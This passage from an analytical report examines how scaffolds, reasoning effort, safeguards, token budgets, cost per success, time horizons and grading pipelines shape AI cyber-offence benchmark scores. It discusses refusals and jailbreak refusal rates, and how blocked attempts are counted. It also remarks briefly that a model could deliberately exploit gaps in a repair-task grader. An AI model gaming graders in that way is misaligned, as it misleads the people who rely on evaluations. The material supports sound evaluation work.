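On average, these five models scored 26 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in Terminus 2, a scaffold that isn't tied to any of them. That is more than the 18 points between the best and worst models in Claude Code. The top model also changed, from GLM-5.2 in Claude Code to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both did better in Claude Code than in their own developers' scaffolds.

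Kimi-K2.6 solved far fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, even though it made a median of 242.5 tool calls per attempt, compared with 68 in Kimi Code. A lack of activity alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores in Terminus 2. Missing results may account for a little of the difference, because Shi and colleagues excluded attempts without a score from the pass rates. They count one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2, which matches the reported 3.7% only if 27 of the 60 attempts received a score. If all 60 were counted, the rate would be 1.7%. Both rates are far below the 16.7% in Kimi Code.

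Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback tool by running the same tasks without it. Across seven models in Claude Code, the tool raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. It helped weaker models most. The three that solved fewer than 10% of the tasks without it gained 22 to 27 percentage points, while Qwen3.8-Max went from 50% to 55%. In Terminus 2, however, four of the five models gained about three points or less, so a gain measured in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

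Other scaffold changes affect how reliably a model succeeds, but not which tasks it can solve. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tests three agent designs with the same basic prompt, tools and memory. The simplest is a single agent, the executor. The second adds an evaluator, which scores each proposed action and can send it back for another try. The third also has a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan before the executor starts. Each design, using GPT-5, made three attempts at each of 30 web challenges.

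| Design | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful attempts out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 |

All three designs score 63% by pass@3, but 40%, 47% and 53% by pass^3, so the choice of design matters more to a defender than to an attacker who can retry. The full design succeeded in eight more attempts than the executor. That difference is about two and a half times the standard error due to luck on these 30 tasks, so the improvement is probably real, at least for this set. The full design also cost less, at $0.59 per challenge instead of $0.90, but took almost three times as long.

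Changing the model had a larger effect. The executor solved 9 of the 30 challenges at least once with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Bouchari and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 19 (63%), and they describe its performance as comparable to that of their own designs. But Claude Code had only one attempt per challenge, so its rate should be compared with the other designs' rates per attempt, which were 50% to 59%. Both the model and the scaffold were different, so it's unclear from this test which was responsible for Claude Code's result.

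Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the agents' shared ceiling of 19 reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but their analysis of the failures shows that at least some of it came from the tools. All the agents failed three challenges that required a web browser, which none of them had. Another challenge required simultaneous actions, and the researchers' own designs could only do one thing at a time.

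### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem in writing before they act. To isolate its effect, testers run the same model in the same scaffold at each setting, as Shi and colleagues did with GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. With the feedback tool, its pass rate was 25.0% at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without the tool, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%.

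High effort scored best both times, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With one attempt at each of 60 tasks, the Wilson intervals for the low and high settings overlap, at 16% to 37% and 27% to 51%. In the main comparison, GLM-5.1 ran at its default effort and scored 23.3% with the tool and 1.7% without, below all three other settings in both cases. Unless the default involves less reasoning than the low setting, differences of a few points here are probably due to chance.

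The effort setting also complicates comparisons between models. Shi and colleagues left every model at its default effort in their main results, and one developer's default may involve much more reasoning than another's. Giving every model the same label wouldn't solve this, since "high" may not mean the same amount of work for each.

### Refusals and safeguards

A model can also fail a task because it refuses the request, the provider's filter blocks the conversation, or the scaffold enforces a safety policy. In a table of success rates, these failures look the same as a lack of ability. To separate them, testers can run the same tasks with safeguards on and off, which usually requires the developer's help. They also need to record refused or blocked attempts separately and check the logs for mislabelled ones. Erdem's scaffold, for example, labelled server overloads as refusals.

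How testers count blocked attempts can change which configuration appears better. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) allowed three attempts at each of 203 tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. It excluded tasks on which safety policies had blocked all three attempts, which left 181 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 197 for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. It excluded none when the same models ran in Inspect ReAct, a general-purpose scaffold.

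| Model and scaffold | Solved | Tasks counted | Reported rate | Rate out of all 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect ReAct | 86 | 203 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 81 | 181 | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Inspect ReAct | 82 | 203 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 86 | 197 | 43.7% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher reported success rate in Codex CLI than in Inspect ReAct, but it solved fewer tasks there. For someone who wants to rely on the public product, a blocked task is a failure, so the relevant rate is 39.9%. Someone assessing risk needs the rate the model would reach without the blocks, which could be anywhere from 40%, if it solved none of the 22 blocked tasks, to 51%, if it solved all of them.

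Refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. According to its safety page for GPT-6 Astra, that boundary can extend to more dual-use requests, which could serve either attack or defence. Thesis9 reports that approved security users can get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less. Two security teams could therefore send the same task to a model with the same name and measure different success rates.

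The refusal rates that OpenAI publishes mostly measure responses to misuse. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures don't measure how often either model turns away a legitimate defender, and a developer could raise its score on such tests by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Measuring how often a model wrongly refuses defenders would require genuine defensive requests sent from ordinary accounts, and people with security experience to judge which refusals were mistakes.

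### Elicitation

Even with safeguards off, a low success rate may only mean that the testers used a poor set-up. In one early case, models did badly on the vulnerability exercises in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark until Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, designed a better agent. According to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the new design raised scores from 5% to 100% on one group of exercises and from 24% to 76% on another.

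Elicitation matters more when interpreting a failure than a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it could solve Zero Energy under the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the conditions tested, but a better set-up might have worked. AISI describes even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Comparisons between models are only fair if the testers put similar effort into each. If AISI's staff had compared a rival in its original set-up with the model they spent two weeks improving, the gain of nearly 10 points would have looked like a difference in ability. Testers can guard against this by deciding in advance how long to spend on each model. They should also develop the set-up on one group of tasks and measure the success rate on another, because a prompt refined on the test tasks may contain hints that don't help elsewhere.

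### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Bouchari and colleagues call the model's role decisive. Shi and colleagues found the scaffold's effects so large that they want leaderboards to disclose it before ranking models. The NYU CTF Bench researchers rank the model and the tools together as the most important factors, well ahead of the prompt.

The disagreement comes in large part from what each group chose to compare. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are a generation apart, while the three designs that Bouchari and colleagues built share most of their parts, so one would expect a large effect from the model and a small one from the scaffold. Shi and colleagues did nearly the reverse, comparing models of roughly the same generation in scaffolds from different developers. Neither study can establish in general how much of a success rate is due to the model, because that share depends on the range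 of models and scaffolds tested.

The two sides also rely on different kinds of task. The evidence for the model comes mainly from capture-the-flag challenges and from Zero Energy, where a model has to keep an attack going for many hours. But AISI's result doesn't show how far a different scaffold would have taken GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence for the scaffold comes from narrower tasks on program code, such as those in SWE-Test and Meta's exercises, where quick feedback on each try can make a large difference.

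Results on capture-the-flag challenges also provide some evidence that the scaffold matters. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) presents CTFAgent, a scaffold that looks up security knowledge for the model as it works. It solved 19 of the 46 challenges in a 2024 competition, far more than an earlier scaffold from NYU, and ranked in the top 23.6% of teams. It did worse on challenges that depended on security tools it couldn't operate.

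Nearly all of this evidence comes from attack tasks that a program can grade. For everyday defence, the British government's pilot projects suggested that the choice of model matters less than how people use it.

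## Token budgets, task length and the cost of a success

An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more. *Reveree* (2026) analyzed 852 failed attempts by agents at reverse engineering. Of these, 50% ended because the token budget ran out, 19% hit a cap on rounds of planning, and 25% ended because the model gave up. More tokens alone would not have made the attempts in that last group succeed.

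Testers can measure how much a token cap lowers the measured success rate by setting a very large budget and recording how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it succeeded. The success rate under any smaller cap is then the share of all attempts that succeeded within that many tokens. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

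### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier history to make room for new work. Irregular did something similar.

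Larger token budgets raised the success rates of older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Attempts at AISI's limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Evaluations become expensive because attempts are repeated. At $10 each, ten attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost about $9,500 per model.

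AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4-point gain would take 2 million extra tokens, the last would take 25 million, and another would take 50 million more. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

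AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. On a suite of about 70 tasks, 8% would be only about six tasks. The study covered only security tasks and couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although the models gained different amounts in the same type of scaffold.

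### Where the curve flattens

AISI also looked for a plateau on its cyber ranges and found none in its study of seven models. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in its range tests and expects performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

A later AISI analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), found less uniform results. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

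McFadyen and colleagues call a curve "still improving" if it rises by more than about 0.3 percentage points over the final doubling of the token budget. This is a low bar, because with five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two more successes in that last doubling are enough to meet it. Their result shows that the models had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but the remaining gains may be small.

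A larger token budget can also fail to improve results. GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large token budget on a programming benchmark, from 16 million to 30 million, raised the score by only 0.3 points. A far larger increase on a medical benchmark raised the score about as little.

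The main evidence on defensive work comes from Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tested models on 39 Cybench challenges and on BOTS v1, an exercise from the software company Splunk. In BOTS v1, the model searches a company's logs to answer 31 scored questions about two intrusions. Each attempt could cost up to $2.10. They then replayed the records and counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

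| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, $2.10 | BOTS v1, $0.80 | BOTS v1, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Claude and DeepSeek gained much more on the attack tasks, but GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive ones. Part of the pattern is due to limited room to improve, since Claude was already above 90% on BOTS v1 at the lower budget and GPT-5.5 was above 90% on Cybench.

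Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS v1 with a cap of $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. They suggest that extra money often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the key piece of evidence. That is plausible, but a limit of 250 messages also stopped some attempts before they had used the full budget. DeepSeek reached that limit in 8 of 93 attempts with the smaller budget and 14 of 93 with the larger one.

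### Expected cost per success

A success rate also doesn't show what the attempts cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a second measure, the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If attempts cost $2 and 5% of them succeed, a success costs $40. If attempts cost $10 and 30% succeed, a success costs about $33, so the more expensive attempts are slightly better value.

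These are averages, and an attacker may have to spend more. With $2 attempts and a 5% success rate, $40 pays for 20 attempts, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 90% chance takes 45 attempts, or $90.

In one of Irregular's examples, a model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at a challenge. Each attempt cost $40.18 on average, which comes to $965 per success. Irregular argues that a task with a manageable cost per success should count as practically solved, however low the success rate. But the $965 is very uncertain. The figures would fit a single success in 24 attempts, for which the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 20%. At the same cost per attempt, a success could then cost from about $200 to $5,400.

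The cost per success also depends on the spending cap the testers set for each attempt. Suppose that of 100 attempts, one succeeds for $1 or less, 20 for $5 or less and 25 for $20 or less. With a $1 cap, the testers spend about $100 for one success. With a $5 cap, they spend about $460 for 20 successes, or $23 each. With a $20 cap, the 75 failures alone cost $1,500, and each success costs about $65. The cost per success falls at first because more attempts get enough budget to finish, then rises because most of the extra money goes to attempts that still fail.

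DeepSeek's cost per success on Cybench rose with the spending cap. With the cap at $0.80, its 117 attempts cost $30.43 and 89 succeeded, or $0.34 per success. With the cap at $2.10, they cost $48.88 and 101 succeeded, or $0.48 per success. The 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 each. Kassianik and colleagues report costs per success about three times as high ($1.03 and $1.45), apparently because they divide the cost of all three attempts at each challenge by the average number of challenges solved in one pass.

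AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, to measure capability without overspending. That budget suits a buyer better than a government assessing risk. In the example with 100 attempts, stopping at $5 would miss a fifth of the successes, and those may include the only successes on the hardest tasks.

A low price per attempt doesn't guarantee a low price per success. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software security tasks, found that openly released models were the cheapest per attempt and the most expensive per success. One of them, GLM-5, cost more than $450 for each task it solved on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In AISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper than Opus 4.5, at $0.28 per task against $12.50, but AISI included only tasks that both models solved every time. The comparison therefore leaves out failures like those that made GLM-5 so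 expensive.

Cost per success treats the price of tokens as the only loss from a failed attempt, which may not be true on a live network. If each failed attempt had a one in five chance of permanently locking the attacker out, an attacker with a 5% success rate per attempt would have only a 21% chance of ever getting in. With a 30% success rate, the chance would be 68%, although the costs per success ($40 and $33) are nearly the same. Irregular accepts that the success rate matters more than the cost for targets like these.

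Defenders have hidden costs too. A failed patch may take a server offline, and somebody has to check every finding. Kassianik and colleagues leave analysts' review time out of their figures.

If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they stopped, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Prices also change, so a report should give token counts alongside dollar amounts.

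### Time horizons

Testers can also describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. The method comes from METR, an American research non-profit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all of them and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve can be written as

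P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert needs for a task, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

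AISI uses the 80% level and caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens. With these settings, it estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on security tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

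A model's horizon, like its success rate, depends on the configuration tested. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. In the same study, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased one model's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at the estimated rate.

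### When a model passes everything

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that the model often fails. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token cap. A curve that drops at 15 hours would fit those results about as well as one that drops at 150, so the data give a lower bound on the horizon but no upper bound. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate horizons.

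METR had the same problem with its mostly software-based tasks. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of its tasks. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A saturated suite also hides differences between models. On Irregular's short vulnerability research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which no later model can beat. Later models can still improve on Irregular's tasks on real software and hardware, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 86 of 226. GPT-6.2 Astra already solves Zero Energy every time, so success on it can no longer show whether a later model is better, though time and cost still can. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's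 quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### What a report has to disclose

*CT0* (2026), which describes a security model and its tests, argues that a score published without its budget measures the budget as much as the model. At a minimum, readers need the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and the number of attempts that ended at each limit. Without that number, they can't tell whether the model failed a task or reached a limit first.

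Reporting the token limit alone is not enough, because some set-ups use far more tokens per attempt than others. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), the average attempt at finding a vulnerability used about 1 million tokens in one configuration and 14.5 million in another. A cap of 2.5 million would be generous for the first and very tight for the second. The report should also state which tokens count towards the cap. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, whereas some published limits cover only output.

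Success rates also depend on the rules for submitting answers. In the AISI security tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task. A defender searching for unknown flaws has no such feedback. On a general-knowledge benchmark, allowing resubmission added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not.

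McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget, and comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. With the curve, a government can check whether success was still rising when the testers stopped, and a security team can look up the success rate at the budget it intends to pay for.

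## How answers are extracted and scored

A success rate also depends on how testers turn a model's output into a mark. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited this process for eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, but some require the model to rate the severity of a vulnerability or name the group behind an attack. The researchers tested two commercial models, four general-purpose open models and four open models specialised for security. They found that a single choice in this process could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, even with the same model and questions.

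### One question through five stages

Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark as five stages, each of which works on the output of the one before:

score = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

Here *m* is the model, *D* the dataset, *P* the prompt, *I* inference (running the model), *E* extraction and scoring, and *A* aggregation.

A question in CTI-Bench, one of the eight benchmarks, describes a use-after-free flaw in the Linux kernel, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The model has to find the matching entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The correct entry is CWE-416.

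The dataset supplies the description and a reference answer. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit. The prompt adds instructions, such as putting only the CWE number on the last line. During inference, the testers' software runs the model under a token limit and sometimes with a stop sequence, a string that ends the output when the model writes it. A program then searches the output for a CWE number and compares it with the reference, so a model that explains the flaw correctly but never gives the number fails. Aggregation turns the results of 1,000 such questions into one percentage.

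The researchers looked for faults at every stage and found 15 recurring kinds, which they call failure modes. They checked each benchmark for each failure mode and found 34 cases among the 120 combinations. Every benchmark had at least two.

To measure the effect of a fault in the later stages, they used re-scoring, which applies a different rule to stored outputs. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the score comes from the rule. A fault in the prompt or inference stage requires re-generation, which means running the model on the questions again under the changed settings. For some faults they could do neither, so they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence because the models may also differ in ability.

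| Stage | Failure mode | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Questions cover mostly recall or mostly analysis | Over 95% of one type, in five benchmarks |
| Dataset | Wrong reference answers | 238 of 998 checked flags |
| Prompt | Model misreads a placeholder in the answer format | 90.9 points (against other models) |
| Prompt | Instructions conflict with the question | One letter given on 33% of multi-answer questions |
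| Prompt | Template doesn't suit the model | 48 points (against other models) |
| Inference | Stop sequence ends the output too early | 85.9 points |
| Inference | Token limit too low for the provider | 81.1 points |
| Inference | Code and documentation use different sampling settings | 40 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Extraction rules disagree about the same output | 79.7 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Unreadable answers left out of the total | 99.8 points |
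| Extraction and scoring | High scores are good on one benchmark and bad on another | 5 places in the ranking |
| Extraction and scoring | Score depends on the style of prompt | 40 points |
| Aggregation | Option probabilities scored instead of written answers | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks give credit under different rules | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Percentages combined from different totals | 90.5 points |

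A reader could not have learned most of these choices from the documentation. Berriche and colleagues looked up nine settings for each benchmark, 72 in all. The documentation omitted 36, and another 8 conflicted with the released code or had conflicting values within it.

### Four faults, step by step

RedSage-Bench uses a line break as its stop sequence, which works for a model that writes its answer on the first line. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers. The software cut it off at a line break in its reasoning, so the grader received an empty output for every question and the model scored 0.0%. When the researchers removed the stop sequence and discarded the reasoning before grading, the score rose to 85.9%. They also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048, so the gain comes from the two changes together.

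On SecEval, the output limit was five tokens, enough for a few letters, but the service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the software stored the error messages as answers. The grader searched these messages for the letters A to D and found a few accidental matches, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

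In one AthenaBench task, the model reads an account of an attack and lists the standard labels for the techniques involved. The grader reads only the last line, so a model that identifies a technique in its reasoning but leaves it off the last line gets no credit for it. Berriche and colleagues tried three prompt modes: the question alone, the question with four worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. Scores differed between modes by up to 40 points, with a median difference of 7. These differences are less clearly an artefact than the effects of the stop sequence or the token limit, because each mode produced new answers and some may have been better.

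The largest effect came from the choice of whether to count unreadable answers. Gemma-4, an open model from Google, was given 1,000 CWE questions like the one about the Linux kernel. In 945 cases it produced text without a CWE number, such as one meaningless number repeated many times. Only two outputs contained a readable answer, and both were right. CTI-Bench's released code leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so it reports two out of two, or 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how well Gemma-4 can answer these questions, since it scored 70.9% after the researchers had also standardised the prompt and settings. Testers must likewise choose whether to count attempts that safeguards block.

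An error of this kind can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. In the standardised set-up, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the CWE questions and 78.3% on SecEval, so it did slightly better on SecEval. Its original scores were 100% and 9.5%, which made it look far better on the CWE questions than on SecEval.

### Wrong reference answers

One question in RedSage-Bench asks for the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the reference answer is 60, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

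To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative sources, then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It judged the reference wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653. It judged both the reference and the models' answer wrong in another 16, and reached no verdict on the remaining 91. Two people reviewed 50 of these judgments and confirmed 46.

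Of the flags that were checked, 23.8% turned out to be errors. Berriche and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of wrong answers in the benchmarks, because they selected these questions for disagreement. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5% of all the questions. The true share could be higher, since the method misses any error that most models share and any question on which their answers are widely spread.

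Some of the 238 are also open to dispute. In one, the US government's vulnerability database lists two severity ratings for the same flaw, from different bodies. The reference answer matches one rating, but GPT-5.4 chose the other because it fits the written description better. Ratings and catalogues also change, so an answer that was right when someone wrote the question may be wrong a year later.

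### Rankings and the choice of a specialised model

These faults can change the order of the models as well as their scores, so a buyer can't rely on the ranking. To test this, Berriche and colleagues built a harness, software that runs all eight benchmarks with consistent settings and, where the tasks allow, a single grader. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

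The exception was GPT-5.4, and only because the original ranking appears to use its repaired score of 81.4% on SecEval. If that ranking had used the 0.3% that the released settings produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first. On two benchmarks, the original order was almost useless as a guide to the new one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions on computer security. On the other six benchmarks, it was between 0.42 and 0.73.

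The researchers checked whether the choice of questions could explain the moves by redrawing the questions at random 5,000 times. Every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. They didn't rerun the models, so this check doesn't cover variation between attempts.

These shifts could affect a security team's decision about whether to use a specialised model. In the original results on MMLU-CS, specialised models took the top three places, led by Primus-Nemotron with 87%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, scored 70%. With the standard harness, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% and Primus-Nemotron 76%, and the best specialised model came sixth. The specialised models' advantage in the original results therefore depended on the set-up.

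The error can also lower a model's score. CyberMetric's prompt shows the answer format with the letter X as a placeholder, and Foundation-Sec, another specialised model, left 490 of the 500 answers blank. It scored 1.0% with that prompt and 85.2% with the standard harness, so a team that saw only the first score might have rejected it for no good reason.

Adding more benchmarks of this type may not help much. In a statistical analysis, a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across all 23 tasks. Models that did well on one task mostly did well on the others, which leaves little evidence that any model is especially strong in a particular area, such as threat intelligence. But tasks that look alike can rank models differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test severity ratings, and their rankings of the ten models agreed only weakly, partly because they use different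 scoring rules.

### Tasks graded by outcome

When a model has to attack or repair a system, the grader usually checks the final state of the system instead of a written answer. The grader then doesn't have to find an answer letter in a paragraph, but it can still accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the model completed the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these requirements into specific checks, such as whether testers clear old data between attempts and whether an automatic solver can complete every task, and adds checks on reporting. They applied it to ten widely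 used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Cybench, the only security benchmark among them, passed every applicable check on task and outcome validity. It lost points for reporting no measure of statistical significance and no score for a trivial agent that does nothing useful.

The same group used the checklist to repair its own security benchmark. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications, each with a reference exploit to show that the task is possible. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main repairs to the grading. One repair affected nine tasks in which the grader had looked for a certain command in the database's log, where it could appear without having been executed. The new version requires the agent to produce data from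 the database. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

The other repair concerned three tasks in which the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader had checked only that something contacted the server, so it also accepted contact from the agent itself. The developers noticed the flaw because a fairly weak agent kept succeeding at a difficult task, which is the kind of result the checklist recommends investigating. This repair lowered success rates by up to 10%. Nine of the 40 tasks can lower the overall success rate by at most 22.5 points, so the 32.5-point fall probably refers to a subset of tasks or includes some chance variation between runs.

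Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed log-in as a success. Other faults could make the result of an attempt depend on timing, for example when the grader and the web application started in the wrong order. Such a fault can cause a correct solution to be scored as a failure.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that a later version, 2.1.0, changed one of the criteria for success again. It lists a published result of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0. That version lacks the repairs, so readers can't compare the score directly with one on a later version.

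Graders can also reject right answers when websites change after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of 46 web-browsing tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, and lowered one agent's score by 28 points. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that some tasks in NYU CTF Bench can't be solved because they lack essential files. Unless testers restore the files or leave those tasks out, every model's success rate on the full set of 200 tasks is too low.

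The clearest measurement of how often a security benchmark accepts wrong answers is for CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities by writing inputs that trigger them. The grader runs each input on a vulnerable version of the program and a fixed one, and accepts it if only the vulnerable version crashes. If the fixed version also repairs other flaws, an input that triggers one of those will pass too. If the repair is incomplete, an input that triggers the right flaw may crash both versions and be rejected.

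*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reviews one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. The grader accepted 1,286 inputs, a pass rate of 85.3%. The review found that 89 of them had triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and that there was too little evidence to judge another 10. If these 99 are not counted as passes, the rate falls to 78.8%. The review also found 20 rejected inputs that had triggered the intended flaw. The review's verdicts came from automatic matching of crash reports and from a language model, and nobody has validated them independently.

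The 6.6-point difference is large compared with the gaps between leading models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 79.0% for GPT-5.4, so the highest and lowest are also 6.6 points apart. Stricter grading might lower all four scores by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged, but a study of one model can't show whether it would.

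A grader for repair tasks needs at least two checks, because a patch that switches off the faulty feature would block the attack but be useless. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 auditing and repair tasks, tests whether the attack fails and whether the software still works. Even a careful grader may have gaps that a model can deliberately exploit.

### Whether a standard harness would settle the matter

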